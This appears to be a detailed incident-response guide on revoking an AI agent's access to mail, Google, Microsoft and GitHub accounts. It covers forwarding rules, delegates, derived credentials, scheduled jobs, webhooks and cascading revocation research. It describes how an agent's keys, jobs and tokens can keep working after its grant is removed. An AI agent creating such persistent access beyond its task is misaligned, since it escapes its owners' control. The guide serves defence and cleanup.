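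The special tokens can last up to 28 hours, and writers disagree about whether that is safe. Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a long token is better because an administrator can end it at any time, whereas an ordinary token ends only at its next renewal. ERNW replies in effect that this is true only if every relevant event triggers revocation. ERNW's concern matters more for an agent, because removing a single app's grant isn't one of the five events that trigger it. If an administrator did only that, a 28-hour token issued at 10:00 might work until 14:00 the next day. Selecting "Revoke sessions" as well triggers one of the five events. Administrators can also set a sign-in frequency policy in advance, which ERNW found shortens these tokens to the usual 60 to 90 minutes.

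*Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a newer option for an agent that acts under its own identity. An administrator can run a command that marks the application as compromised, which triggers revocation through the same system. The command works only if the application's tokens support continuous access evaluation, so the administrator should also block the application.

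### When to suspend a working person's account

Suspension is the broadest way to cut off a single user's access, and it can seriously disrupt that person's work. According to Google's *Suspend a user temporarily*, as of June 2026, a suspended user can't open Gmail or Drive, and Google blocks new mail and calendar invitations. A salesperson suspended for an afternoon could miss a customer's order altogether. After an administrator re-enables a Microsoft account, access typically takes 15 minutes to return in SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange, according to Microsoft.

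The risk of waiting depends mainly on what the agent could do in the meantime. In an hour, an agent that could only read a calendar might copy a few more appointments, while one with an administrator role could create new accounts that would each need their own investigation.

Immediate suspension is right if the agent is still making harmful changes that the owner can't stop, had administrator rights through the user's account, or controlled a browser session that nobody can locate. It is also right if there are signs of an intruder in the logs. Before suspending an administrator, someone should make sure another administrator can carry out the remaining steps.

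The user can usually keep working if the agent is known, has stopped and had narrow scopes, and there is no sign that it created credentials. In that case, the administrator revokes the grant, ends the user's sessions and resets the password if the agent could have learned it. The user then has to sign in again everywhere, which rarely takes more than a few minutes. The owner of a personal account has no administrator to suspend it, but can take much the same steps by removing the app, changing the password, signing out other devices and deleting any app passwords.

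In the cases in between, the agent had broad access but nobody knows whether it misused that access. Here it makes sense to suspend the account briefly, until the administrator has revoked the grants and disabled the derived credentials. Microsoft recommends keeping a compromised account disabled until the investigation is complete. That is usually too long for a known agent, because separating its edits from the owner's could take days, and the agent can't regain access once the grants and credentials are disabled.

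The administrator should remove the agent's grant before lifting the suspension. Google says that suspension resets OAuth tokens, but Nudge Security's *OAuth grants* (2023) reports that the grants remain and become active again when the user returns. The post is three years old, and Nudge Security sells a tool for removing such grants. Still, Google's checklist has administrators revoke the user's tokens and remove app passwords after suspending the account and before restoring it. That order avoids the problem whichever source is right.

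## Finding and removing changes to a mailbox

Once the agent can no longer get back into the account, the owner can start repairs. The mailbox should come first, because a forwarding rule sends out a copy of each new message and providers keep deleted mail for only a limited time.

Before removing a setting, the owner should take a screenshot of it, including any conditions, addresses and folders, to know later which messages to look for. Outlook lets the owner switch a rule off without deleting it. *How to remediate a compromised user account and mailbox in Office 365*, a guide from the hosting company Rackspace, suggests doing this for rules that need a closer look. Gmail doesn't let the owner switch a filter off, but the owner can export it to a file before deleting it.

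The table shows where the owner can find and remove each kind of change.

| Change | Where it is in Gmail's settings | Where it is in Outlook | What removal doesn't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding of all mail | "Forwarding and POP/IMAP" | Settings, "Mail", "Forwarding" | Copies already sent out |
| Rules and filters | "Filters and Blocked Addresses" | Settings, "Mail", "Rules" | Messages already moved, deleted or forwarded |
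| Delegates | "Accounts", under "Grant access to your account" | Delegate settings; some permissions only an administrator can see | Anything the delegate read, sent or deleted |
| Folder permissions | Gmail has none | The folder's own sharing settings | Anything the other person read or changed |
| Send-as addresses | "Accounts", under "Send mail as" | The administrator's page for the mailbox | Messages already sent |
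| Reply-to address | The address's entry under "Send mail as" | Account settings in the mail program, if it has them | Replies that went elsewhere |
| Signature | "General" | Signature settings | Messages that already carry it |
| Automatic replies | "General", under "Vacation responder" | Automatic reply settings | Anything people did because of a reply |

In Google Workspace, an administrator can read a user's forwarding and other settings through the Gmail API. Google also tells administrators to go through the filters with the user, who is more likely to know which ones belong there. In Microsoft 365, an administrator needs several views because none shows everything.

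### Forwarding that applies to the whole mailbox

Once someone turns on forwarding for a Gmail account, Gmail forwards every new message except spam. According to Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account*, as of August 2026, the account can keep a copy in the inbox or archive it. Archived copies are under "All Mail", so the inbox looks unusually quiet. To turn off forwarding, the owner selects "Disable forwarding" and then "Save Changes". This doesn't stop filters that forward selected messages, so the owner should delete those too, and then remove the unfamiliar address from the list of forwarding addresses so that no later filter can use it.

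Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, stores this kind of forwarding as properties of the mailbox, separately from its rules. Microsoft's instructions of May 2026 name three properties to check:

- `ForwardingAddress` holds a recipient inside the organisation.
- `ForwardingSmtpAddress` holds an outside recipient.
- `DeliverToMailboxAndForward` determines whether the mailbox also keeps a copy. If it is set to "False", the owner never receives the forwarded messages.

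If a mailbox has both an internal and an outside forwarding address, Exchange forwards only to the internal one. Clearing only the internal address could therefore start forwarding to the outside one. The safe course is to clear both together and then read the properties again.

### Rules that forward, move or delete

An agent could have created a harmful rule or filter while trying to help. For example, a rule meant to clear newsletters out of the inbox might also catch a supplier's invoices because they contain the word "unsubscribe".

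Microsoft explains that if a forwarding rule redirects a message, the mailbox doesn't receive it, so the owner may have nothing to find. Rules that move mail usually leave the message somewhere in the account. Microsoft says mail in hijacked accounts is commonly moved to the Notes, Junk Email and RSS Subscriptions folders, which few people open regularly. The security company Proofpoint says intruders use such rules to hide replies and warnings from the account's owner. An agent's rule could do the same by accident, so it is worth looking for missed security alerts as well as missed business mail.

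Outlook's Sweep feature, which clears out mail from chosen senders, needs a separate check. Some of its rules run at intervals instead of acting on each message as it arrives. Office 365 for IT Pros' *OWA's Sweep Feature Uses Both Inbox and Sweep Rules* (2022) describes a rule that moves a sender's messages out of the inbox after seven days. The mailbox's owner might then find no ordinary rule that explains why a message left the inbox a week after it arrived.

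To delete a Gmail filter, the owner clicks "Delete" beside it and confirms, as Writtenhouse explains in *How to Automatically Forward Specific Emails in Gmail*. In Outlook, the owner deletes the rule from the list. Messages that the filter or rule has already moved stay where they are.

### Why one settings page is not enough

If copies of a company's invoices are reaching an outside address, the cause could be an inbox rule, the mailbox's forwarding property or a mail-flow rule that covers the whole organisation. Microsoft's *All you need to know about automatic email forwarding in Exchange Online* (2021), last updated in December 2023, adds two sources that are easier to overlook, Power Automate (Microsoft's tool for building automated workflows) and rules attached to Outlook's automatic replies. Outlook sends each correspondent only one automatic reply, but an attached rule forwards every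 message for as long as automatic replies are on.

An administrator can run commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, to see most of these settings. Each view leaves something out:

| View | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in Outlook or its web version | Ordinary inbox rules | Hidden rules, mailbox forwarding, mail-flow rules |
| `Get-InboxRule` | Ordinary inbox rules | Hidden rules, rules that run only in the Outlook program, separate Sweep rules |
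| `Get-InboxRule` with `-IncludeHidden` | Ordinary and hidden inbox rules | Rules that run only in the Outlook program, separate Sweep rules |
| `Get-SweepRule` | Separate Sweep rules | All other rules and forwarding |
| `Get-Mailbox` | Mailbox forwarding | Every kind of rule |
| "Mail flow" and then "Rules" in the Exchange admin center | Rules for the whole organisation | Settings of individual mailboxes |
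| The user's list of flows in Power Automate | Automated workflows | Everything set in Exchange |

The entry for rules that run only in the Outlook program comes from the technical site Windows OS Hub. To see those rules, someone has to open Outlook on the user's own computer. Microsoft's *Get-InboxRule*, as of February 2026, documents the `-IncludeHidden` switch and limits a separate switch for Sweep rules to organisations that run their own Exchange servers. In the cloud service, administrators use *Get-SweepRule* to list Sweep rules and *Remove-SweepRule* to delete them. One of Microsoft's examples deletes every Sweep rule in a mailbox, so an administrator who wants to remove only the agent's needs to specify the rule.

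Older guides, including Rackspace's, describe how administrators can read another user's rules in the Exchange admin center. ManageEngine, which sells software for checking these rules, says in *How to view user mailbox rules in Microsoft 365* that Microsoft has deprecated that option and that PowerShell is now the only built-in way to check rules across an organisation.

Hidden rules are probably rare after an ordinary agent, but checking for them takes only one extra word in the command. Office Watch's *Hidden Inbox Rules That Let Hackers Spy on Your Microsoft 365 Email* (2026) reports that such rules can also be missing from the audit log. Microsoft declined to treat them as a security flaw in 2018 because creating one requires control of the account, but that doesn't help an owner who gave an agent that control. Exchange has some hidden rules of its own, such as the one for junk mail,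 so the administrator should read what a rule does before deleting it.

Organisation-wide mail rules need checking only if the agent had administrator rights or used an administrator's account. Tenable's *6.2.1 (L1) Ensure all forms of mail forwarding are blocked and/or disabled*, a security checklist, calls for deleting every mail-flow rule that redirects mail to outside domains. When cleaning up after an agent, it is better to disable an unfamiliar rule first and ask who needs it, because deleting it changes mail handling for everyone it covers.

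### A rule that would not delete

In February 2026, a user of Microsoft's consumer mail service asked for help on the company's support forum with a rule that forwarded all new mail to an unknown address and couldn't be deleted (Legebokoff, 2026, *Compromised Account*). Existing and incoming messages had also been replaced with a demand for money. The user had already changed the password twice and signed out of all devices.

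An automated answer suggested finding the rule with PowerShell, but this advice applied only to people with administrator access. The suggested command also lacked the switch for hidden rules, though the rule wasn't hidden, since Legebokoff could see it. A forum moderator suggested turning off forwarding, trying again to delete the rule, removing unfamiliar apps and signing out of all sessions. The moderator asked the next day whether this had worked, but the thread contains no reply.

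The thread is one person's account of a suspected hack, with no confirmed cause or fix and no AI agent involved. It does show how few tools the owner of a personal account has when the settings page fails. The thread doesn't establish whether the page refused to delete the rule or the rule came back after deletion, which another owner should check early. A rule that comes back suggests that something still has access, so the owner should return to cutting off credentials. If the page refuses to delete the rule, the owner can try a different mail program and then contact the provider.

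Classic Outlook for Windows also has a command, `Outlook.exe /cleanrules`, that deletes every rule in the mailbox, including hidden ones. Office Watch advises first copying any rules the owner wants to keep. The command is a last resort because the owner then has to rebuild those rules by hand.

### Three months of selected mail

In *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2022), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes mailbox rules that ran unnoticed at a hypermarket chain. An attacker had got into several mailboxes and created rules that moved any message containing expressions such as "invoice", "payment" or "bank account details" to an unused folder and forwarded it to an outside address.

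The company discovered the rules three months after the attacker set them up, when its monitoring system flagged the folders. By then the attacker had posed as a supplier, persuaded the company to change that supplier's bank details and sent several fake invoices. The company never established how the attacker got in. On Microsoft 365, the sign-in details from the first day would have disappeared from Entra's own logs long before the company found the rules.

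The attacker wanted payment information, but the rules also picked up personal data about 99 employees. For 89 of them, the messages contained a name and one month's wage. For the other ten, whose contracts had ended, they also contained details such as marital status, number of children and working hours. The company told only those ten. The EDPB said the company should have told all 99, because the breach was likely to put them at high risk even if the attacker wasn't after personal data.

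To find out what a rule caught, an owner can search the mailbox using the rule's own conditions, from the day it began to the day it stopped. The rule's name and apparent purpose aren't enough to judge by. The provider's delivery logs can show some of the mail that is no longer in the mailbox.

Even this search shows only the minimum that was exposed. National Law Review's *Do Email Compromises to Intercept Wire Payments Require Notification Under GDPR* points out that the EDPB, in its draft guidelines, considered only the forwarded messages and didn't say whether a company must review the whole mailbox. An agent with permission to read mail may also have copied messages without forwarding them, and a list of forwarded mail won't show those.

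The company in the example changed the passwords, blocked mail to the attacker's address, told the attacker's email provider, removed the rules and set up an alert for new ones. As alternatives to the alert, the EDPB suggests letting only IT staff create forwarding rules, or having staff who handle financial data check their own rules at least once a week. It also calls for promptly fixing the weaknesses that let the rules run for so long, including by improving change controls and incident detection.

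The attacker had set up similar rules in several mailboxes, and an agent that many employees have connected could do the same. Elastic's guide *Microsoft 365 Suspicious Inbox Rule to Delete or Move Emails* recommends searching the audit logs for other new inbox rules across the organisation if more than one account may be affected.

### Limits on forwarding outside the organisation

Google and Microsoft restrict automatic forwarding in different ways. Gmail's verification of forwarding addresses protects strangers from unwanted mail, but it protects the mailbox owner much less, because whoever controls the receiving address can approve the forwarding, and an old address may already be verified. Google said in May 2024 that work and school accounts can forward to a user or group in the same organisation without verification, so internal forwarding needs a separate check.

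Microsoft's default policy blocks automatic forwarding from an organisation's mailboxes to outside addresses. The policy's setting, "Automatic - System-controlled", once allowed forwarding, but according to a Microsoft page from July 2024 it now means "Off" for all customers. A Microsoft forum moderator repeated this in April 2026 in reply to Maxwell's *Question on Forwarding* (2026). Because the name is ambiguous and its meaning has changed, an administrator should choose "Off" explicitly.

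The block has several gaps:

- It doesn't affect forwarding between people in the same organisation.
- Administrators can exempt particular users. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Clamps Down on Automatic Mail Forwarding in Exchange Online* (2020) argues that each exemption should need a business reason. Exempt mailboxes are the first ones to check after an agent.
- It didn't cover forwarding through Power Automate, according to Microsoft's article as updated in December 2023. A suitable mail-flow rule could block that.
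- It doesn't stop a rule from moving or deleting mail.

Organisations can also block forwarding by destination with the "Remote domains" setting. A forwarded message goes out only if both controls allow it. CISA's *Microsoft Exchange Online*, a set of security requirements for US government agencies, has administrators turn off forwarding for the default entry and then for every other listed domain. Changing only the default would leave forwarding open to any domain with its own entry.

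The mailbox owner may get no warning when a forwarded message is blocked. Under the default policy, Microsoft sends an error message to the person who wrote the original email. If a customer reports a bounce saying that the organisation "does not allow external forwarding", the mailbox probably contains a forwarding rule. A block by the remote-domain setting is harder to notice, because it drops the forwarded copy without sending an error message. Administrators can check Microsoft's report of automatically forwarded messages to see which users' mail is leaving the organisation.

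### People and addresses with access to the mailbox

A delegate is another person who can use the mailbox through their own account. Changing the owner's password doesn't remove delegates, because they never need that password. In Gmail, a delegate can read, send and delete messages, and the owner can remove a delegate in the "Accounts" tab.

Exchange divides delegated access to a mailbox into three permissions, which an administrator can see on the mailbox's delegation page. "Full Access" lets someone open the mailbox, "Send As" lets them send mail that appears to come from its owner, and "Send on Behalf" lets them send mail that shows both names. Full Access doesn't include the right to send, and removing it leaves the two sending permissions in place, so the administrator has to check all three.

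Someone may also have permission to open just one folder, such as the inbox or calendar. The delegation page doesn't list these permissions. The owner can find them in the folder's properties in Outlook, and an administrator can read them with `Get-MailboxFolderPermission`, one folder at a time. The "Default" entry is also worth checking because it applies to everyone in the organisation who has no entry of their own. A human assistant may have had access for years, so the owner should ask before removing a familiar name.

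In Exchange, "send as" permission lets another person send from the owner's address, whereas in Gmail a send-as address is an extra address from which the owner's mailbox can send. If an agent added a Gmail send-as address and made it the default, the owner's new messages may go out under the wrong address. The owner should choose the correct default before deleting the address the agent added.

### Settings that mislead the people who write back

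A changed reply-to address is hard to notice because the diverted replies never reach the inbox. The easiest test is to send a message to another account, press "Reply" there and see which address appears. Correcting the setting doesn't fix messages already sent, and their recipients may reply to the wrong address months later. The owner may have to send recent correspondents the right one.

The same test message will show a changed signature. Microsoft lists a fake banking signature among the signs of a hijacked account, and an agent could do similar damage by inserting an outdated phone number or payment instruction. The owner should also check any mail program that keeps its own signatures, such as a phone's mail app.

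An automatic reply can disclose information, such as a colleague's name or travel dates, to anyone who writes in. It can also direct customers to another address. Turning it off stops further replies but doesn't correct the earlier ones. In Outlook, the owner should also delete any rule attached to automatic replies, because it could resume forwarding the next time they are turned on.

### Recovering the mail the owner missed

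Mail that a bad rule has hidden stays hidden after the owner deletes the rule. Some of it may be urgent, such as a payment reminder, a court date or a warning about another account. The owner should search every folder, including archived mail, spam and trash, for messages that match the rule's conditions. Sorting by date works better than looking for unread messages, because the rule may have marked the hidden ones as read.

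The trash is the first place to check, because Gmail normally deletes messages from it after 30 days. A Google Workspace administrator can usually restore them for another 25 days, but the owner of a personal account doesn't have this option. Suppose an agent created a filter in a Workspace account on 3 March that sent a supplier's messages to the trash, and the owner finds it on 20 April. Messages from the first two and a half weeks have already left the trash. The administrator can still restore them, but the earliest will be unrecoverable after 27 April.

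In Exchange Online, messages removed from the Deleted Items folder normally remain recoverable for 14 days, which an administrator can extend to 30. The owner can restore them with Outlook's option for recovering deleted items. An organisation's retention rules may keep mail for longer or shorter periods in either system. If the backlog is large, an administrator can place the mailbox on legal hold, which preserves whatever hasn't yet expired. According to Google's checklist, users on an edition with Vault, Google's archiving service, can recover permanently deleted mail.

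If a message can't be recovered, the delivery log may still show its sender and date. The owner can then ask the sender for another copy. This compensates for the loss rather than restoring the original, since the new copy arrives late and may lack the original attachments.

The owner then has to deal with each recovered message. A late invoice may need an explanation as well as payment. If a message changes a supplier's bank details, someone should call the supplier on a number the company already had, given what happened to the hypermarket chain. If the account sent misleading messages, NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, advises telling the recipients as soon as possible. As of January 2026, its sample warning identifies the misleading message by sender and subject.

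## Finding and removing credentials and administrator changes

The owner has to disable derived credentials before starting repairs. Providers list these credentials in several places, and most don't appear on the page where the owner removed the agent.

### Where each credential appears

| Credential | Where the owner finds it | How to revoke it | What the agent needed to create it |
|---|---|---|---|
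| App password, Google | The account's "App passwords" page, under 2-Step Verification | Delete it there, or from the user's page in the Admin console | A signed-in browser |
| App password, Microsoft | The user's "Security info" page | Delete the entry | A signed-in browser |
| API key, Google Cloud | The project's "APIs & Services", "Credentials" | Delete the key | An API permission or a browser |
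| Service-account key, Google Cloud | "IAM & Admin", "Service Accounts", then the account's "Keys" tab | Disable the key, then delete it | An API permission or a browser |
| Application secret or certificate, Microsoft | Entra's "App registrations", then "Certificates & secrets" | Delete the entry | An API permission or a browser |
| User's SSH key, GitHub | "Settings", "SSH and GPG keys" | Delete the key | An API permission or a browser |
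| Deploy key, GitHub | The repository's "Settings", "Security", "Deploy keys" | Delete the key | An API permission or a browser |
| Personal access token, GitHub | The user's "Settings", "Developer settings" | Delete the token | A signed-in browser |
| Grant to a further application | The account's list of connected apps | Remove the application | Usually a browser; in Microsoft's directory, some API permissions are enough |
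| Scheduled script, Google Apps Script | The "Triggers" page in Apps Script | Delete the trigger, then remove the script's access | Usually a browser, to approve the script |
| Webhook, GitHub | The repository's "Settings", "Webhooks" | Delete the webhook | An API permission or a browser |

An SSH key lets a program sign in without a password, and a deploy key is an SSH key that gives access to a single code repository. The locations listed for both come from GitHub's undated reference on credential types. The Google and Microsoft entries give the usual menu locations, which the companies sometimes change.

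The last column can help show where an unfamiliar credential came from. An agent with only an API grant could not have created a Google app password, so the owner should look for a signed-in browser or another person with access.

An app password gives access to the user's mail without a second sign-in step. An ordinary Google Cloud API key mainly identifies the project making a request and can't give access to anyone's mailbox by itself. A service-account key is more serious because its holder can act as the service account, with all its roles. If the account also has domain-wide delegation, the holder can reach every user's data within the delegated scopes.

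Creation dates help narrow the search for deploy keys that the agent added. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys*, an undated page whose examples use the March 2026 version of the interface, each deploy key's record includes its creation date, its last-use date, the user who added it and whether it is read-only. The record lists a user rather than an application, so a key that the agent added may appear under the owner's name. GitHub's *Finer-grained OAuth scopes for SSH keys* (2014) explains that GitHub made keys unchangeable that year, so the agent did not create or alter any key older than its grant.

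GitHub also emails the account owner whenever someone adds an SSH key, according to GitHub's *Enhanced OAuth security for SSH keys*. These emails are a second record of new keys. An agent with access to the mailbox could have moved or deleted the emails, so the owner should search the trash as well.

Deleting a credential doesn't require knowing its secret value, but the value can help an administrator remove a credential they can't see. On GitHub, for example, organisation owners can't see their members' classic personal access tokens, an older type of token that users create for their own programs. Anyone who has a token's value can submit it to GitHub for revocation, even without signing in, so an administrator who finds one in the agent's run log can revoke it without waiting for the employee.

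### Jobs that run without the agent

If an agent added a scheduled job to a GitHub repository, GitHub will go on issuing tokens to that job after the owner has revoked the agent's access. GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs, creates a new token when each job starts and ends it when the job finishes. Nobody can revoke these tokens by hand. According to GitHub, an administrator can disable Actions on the repository during an incident, which prevents new tokens. The administrator can then read the job files and delete those the agent added before turning Actions back on.

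A script in Google Apps Script runs under its own grant from the user who approved it, so neither removing the agent's grant nor changing the password stops it. Deleting the trigger stops the script from running on schedule. The owner should also remove the script from the list of connected apps, or something else could still start it.

A webhook is an instruction to send a message to a web address whenever something happens, such as a change to a repository. The service itself sends the data, so the webhook needs no token and would keep working after the owner revoked every credential in the account. Other webhooks let anyone who knows a secret address post messages into a company's chat channel. The owner should replace that address if the agent could have seen it.

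### Why some derived credentials end with their parent

Revoking a credential also ends the credentials created with it only if the service records the link between them and follows it at revocation. HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues temporary credentials, does both. HashiCorp's *Tokens* explains that a token created with another token normally becomes its child. Revoking the parent also revokes its children, their children, and any temporary credentials Vault issued to them, such as a database password. This is meant to stop a user from escaping revocation by endlessly creating new tokens.

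Vault also allows orphan tokens, which have no parent. Users with enough privileges can create them deliberately, and any sign-in through a method other than an existing token also creates one. An agent that signed in twice may therefore have two separate families of tokens, and revoking one leaves the other working.

HashiCorp's *token revoke* describes a command that revokes a token and all its child tokens by default, but leaves the child tokens valid in "orphan" mode. An administrator cleaning up after an agent would normally want the default. If someone has already used orphan mode, the child tokens are no longer linked to the agent's token, and the administrator has to find them individually.

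Vault lists tokens by "accessors", reference numbers that let an administrator look up or revoke a token without seeing it. Waiting for leftover tokens to expire is unreliable because a program can keep a "periodic" token alive indefinitely by renewing it on time. An ordinary token lasts at most 32 days under the default settings.

OAuth has no general equivalent of this family tree. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another that works with a different service. In its example, a website receives a user's access token and exchanges it for a one-minute token to call a system behind the site. The RFC describes the exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens. It may be desirable to revoke the new token when the old one is revoked, but that depends on the system.

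The missing link matters little for a token that lasts one minute, but it matters more when the exchange also produces a refresh token. Jones and colleagues say that servers typically won't issue a refresh token, but can when a program needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. An administrator who knows that the agent exchanged tokens should therefore find out which tokens each receiving service issued, and revoke them there.

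The administrator may also find those tokens easier to trace if they were issued through delegation, as defined in the standard, rather than impersonation. With delegation, the new token can identify both the user and the program acting for the user. With impersonation, the receiving service treats the program as the user, so its logs may not mention the agent.

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes adding cascading revocation to OAuth. An administrator would name an agent and choose how many levels of its sub-agents to revoke, from none to all. The server would reply with a list of the agents it had revoked and any failures, which is more informative than RFC 7009's plain success message. But this is an individual draft that expires on 29 October 2026, and its security section is still empty, so the owner can't expect a provider to support it.

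### What GitHub does with keys made through an application

GitHub follows the link in some cases and ignores it in others. GitHub gives these rules for deploy keys:

| What created the deploy key | What the owner does | What happens to the key |
|---|---|---|
| A token belonging to an OAuth app | Revokes the token | GitHub deletes it |
| A personal access token | Deletes the token | GitHub deletes it |
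| A personal access token | Regenerates the token | It keeps working |
| A GitHub App acting for a user | Revokes the app's token | It keeps working |
| A GitHub App acting under its own identity | Uninstalls or deletes the app | It keeps working |

An agent can connect to GitHub through an OAuth app or a GitHub App, and a user may not notice which kind it uses. The kind determines whether the keys it created still work after the app is removed. A GitHub App's own tokens last only one hour, or eight when it acts for a user, but a deploy key created with one of those tokens has no expiry date. GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy [GA]* (2024) recommends GitHub Apps as a more secure alternative to deploy keys. That advice is sound for new connections, but removing a GitHub App does not remove the deploy keys it created.

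The effect of revoking a credential also depends on who revokes it. Deleting a personal access token deletes its deploy keys, but when an organisation owner revokes a member's fine-grained token (a newer type with narrower permissions), SSH keys created with it continue to work, according to GitHub. The token can also still read the organisation's public resources, and the member can assign it to the organisation again. The administrator should therefore ask the member to delete the token and check the keys separately.

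GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* explains that a deploy key stays active after its creator loses access to the repository, because the key belongs to the repository. GitLab's *Deploy keys* says that GitLab, by contrast, rejects a key if an administrator has blocked its owner. Unblocking the owner can make the key work again, so the administrator should delete the agent's key first. A GitLab key can also serve several projects, and disabling it in one doesn't disable it in the others.

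An organisation that doesn't need deploy keys can turn them all off on GitHub. GitHub introduced this policy in October 2024 and set it to "disabled" for new organisations, but left deploy keys enabled for existing ones. Even when deploy keys are disabled, the agent's keys are worth deleting in case someone later turns deploy keys back on.

### Remove every descendant or keep some

Deleting everything the agent created, directly or indirectly, is the simplest policy. It can also break services that other people depend on. In Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, the classification of ways to withdraw a permission has three dimensions:

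- **Propagation** concerns the people or programs that the recipient went on to authorise. The revocation can stop at the recipient or continue to them.
- **Dominance** concerns permissions that the recipient also holds from someone else. The revocation can leave those in place or override them.
- **Resilience** concerns later grants. The revocation can simply delete the permission, or it can also forbid it, so that a new grant has no effect.

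Vault's default revoke command propagates to child tokens, while its orphan mode leaves them active. Removing an app from a Google account isn't resilient because the user can approve it again, but blocking the app is resilient. The right choice depends partly on why the owner is revoking the permission. When an employee moves to another department, the access they gave colleagues was probably legitimate and should stay. If an agent misused its access, the owner has good reason to distrust whatever it authorised.

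Suppose a company approves an agent, which uses its grant to create an API key, K1. The agent then uses K1 to create another key, K2, and to connect an invoicing service, S. Someone else at the company has separately authorised S.

```
Company → agent's grant → K1 → K2
                          K1 → S
Company → colleague → S
```

The company now wants to remove the agent and everything that depends on it, while keeping what the colleague set up.

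| Policy | What it removes besides the grant | What it wrongly keeps | What it wrongly breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke only the agent's grant | Nothing | K1 and K2 | Nothing |
| Also remove what the grant created directly | K1 | K2 | Nothing |
| Remove every descendant | K1, K2 and S | Nothing | S |
| Remove every descendant at one provider, when K2 is at another | K1 and S | K2 | S |
| Remove whatever has no other support | K1 and K2 | Nothing | Nothing |

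Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the last policy precisely for networks of agents. They start with a graph, G, in which each arrow, or edge, shows one party authorising another. Some trusted starting point, here the company, has authority of its own. If e is the edge that someone withdraws, the parties that should lose their authority are

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where "reach" means everything that can be reached from the starting point by following the arrows. Before the revocation, the company can reach the agent's grant, K1, K2, the colleague and S. Without the arrow to the agent's grant, it can reach only the colleague and S. The difference is the agent's grant, K1 and K2, so those are what the company should remove.

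Liu and colleagues compared policies by simulating 1,960 withdrawals on records of agent workflows they had run themselves. Removing every descendant gave the correct result in only 35.7% of cases, and wrongly cut off a shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent had another source of authority. Removing only the descendants that one organisation could see was correct in 49.0% of cases, but missed something in all 880 cases where the correct removal crossed into another organisation. Their own method was always correct only because they used it to define the correct result. The workflows were also designed for the experiment, so the percentages don't show how often real accounts have these problems.

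The formula can miss something when the company removes several things at once and checks each separately. Suppose two agents have each authorised S, the colleague has not, and the company is removing both agents. An administrator who checks each agent separately will see that S still has support from the other, and so will leave S running with no valid support. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, combining separate checks missed at least one party in about 21% of such cases. The administrator can avoid this by removing both agents from the graph before checking whether S still has support.

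### When independent support is not enough

Even if the graph shows that someone had a right to authorise S, S may still have permissions that should be removed. For example, the colleague may have allowed S only to read invoices, while the agent also allowed it to change them. S should then keep its permission to read invoices and lose its permission to change them. The administrator therefore has to go through the graph separately for each permission.

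A key also differs from the agents in the VERA study because it works for anyone who has a copy. If the agent could read the key that S uses, the colleague's authorisation doesn't make that key safe. The company can keep the service running but should issue it a new key and delete the old one. It should also replace any passwords and keys that the agent may have found in copied files.

VERA's rule also assumes that one valid authorisation is enough. If company policy requires two people to approve S and the agent supplied one of the approvals, S should stop until a second person approves it.

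In a personal account, it is usually reasonable to delete every credential created since the agent received its grant, then replace the few that turn out to be needed. In a company, this can be very disruptive. GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* warns that deleting all of one's credentials is irreversible and will break scripts and automated processes that use them. GitHub also warns that restoring the original state after an enterprise-wide deletion could take months of work. Even an enterprise-wide deletion doesn't affect deploy keys, so it could break hundreds of harmless connections and still leave a deploy key the agent created working.

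It is better for a company to remove K1 and K2 immediately, then ask the colleague about S. If S could do serious damage, the administrator can suspend it while waiting for an answer. The colleague should confirm the authorisation from memory or from a record that predates the agent, because an agent using the colleague's account could have created a later record.

### Why current permissions do not show what to remove

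A list of current permissions shows that S has access, but not whether that access depends on the agent. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation withdraws the permission it gave to the agent's manager. The export should not go ahead if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it should if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. Before the withdrawal, the list of permissions would be the same in both cases.

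Choi and colleagues prove that, with N people or agents below the starting point, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories can give the same picture of who can reach whom but require different decisions later. With five people or agents, that is at least 1,024 histories. An administrator therefore needs to know who authorised what, and to save that information before deleting anything that records it.

Their experiments are also relevant to an owner who asks a language model which keys to keep. They built 32 pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. With the full history, GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 pairs. With a short summary it did so in none, because the two cases in each pair had identical summaries. The cases were artificial, and the test with the full history used only one model. Still, an owner who asks a model for this help should give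 it the complete log rather than a summary.

Choi and colleagues also note that when authorisations lose their support, a system can either delete them (a cascading rule) or keep them in storage (a persistent rule), in which case they can take effect again if the party that issued them regains its authority. Suppose an administrator disables K1 and the service then refuses K2 because its parent is inactive. If someone later re-enables K1 by mistake, K2 may start working again too. Nudge Security reported similar behaviour for app grants when a suspended Google user returns. Deleting K2 as well is safer, even if it no longer works.

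### Following the chain through an administrator console

An agent with administrator rights can leave changes that affect people who never used it. These are the main ones to check:

| Change | Where to look | How to remove it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | The user list, sorted by creation date if possible | Suspend the account, then delete it once nobody needs its data | Guest accounts and service accounts |
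| New roles | "Admin roles" in Google's console; "Roles & admins" in Entra | Remove the role from the user or application | Roles that come through a group; Microsoft roles that a user can activate later |
| Domain-wide delegation | The API controls in Google's security settings | Delete the entry for the agent's client ID | The service account's keys and its other roles |
| Application approvals | Google's app access controls; "Permissions" under Entra's "Enterprise applications" | Withdraw the approval | A changed setting that lets users approve more apps themselves |
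| Recovery details | The user's security page; "Authentication methods" in Entra | Delete unfamiliar phones, addresses and passkeys | Details on other administrators' accounts |
| Log settings | Audit, retention, export and alert settings | Turn logging and alerts back on | The period when they were off |

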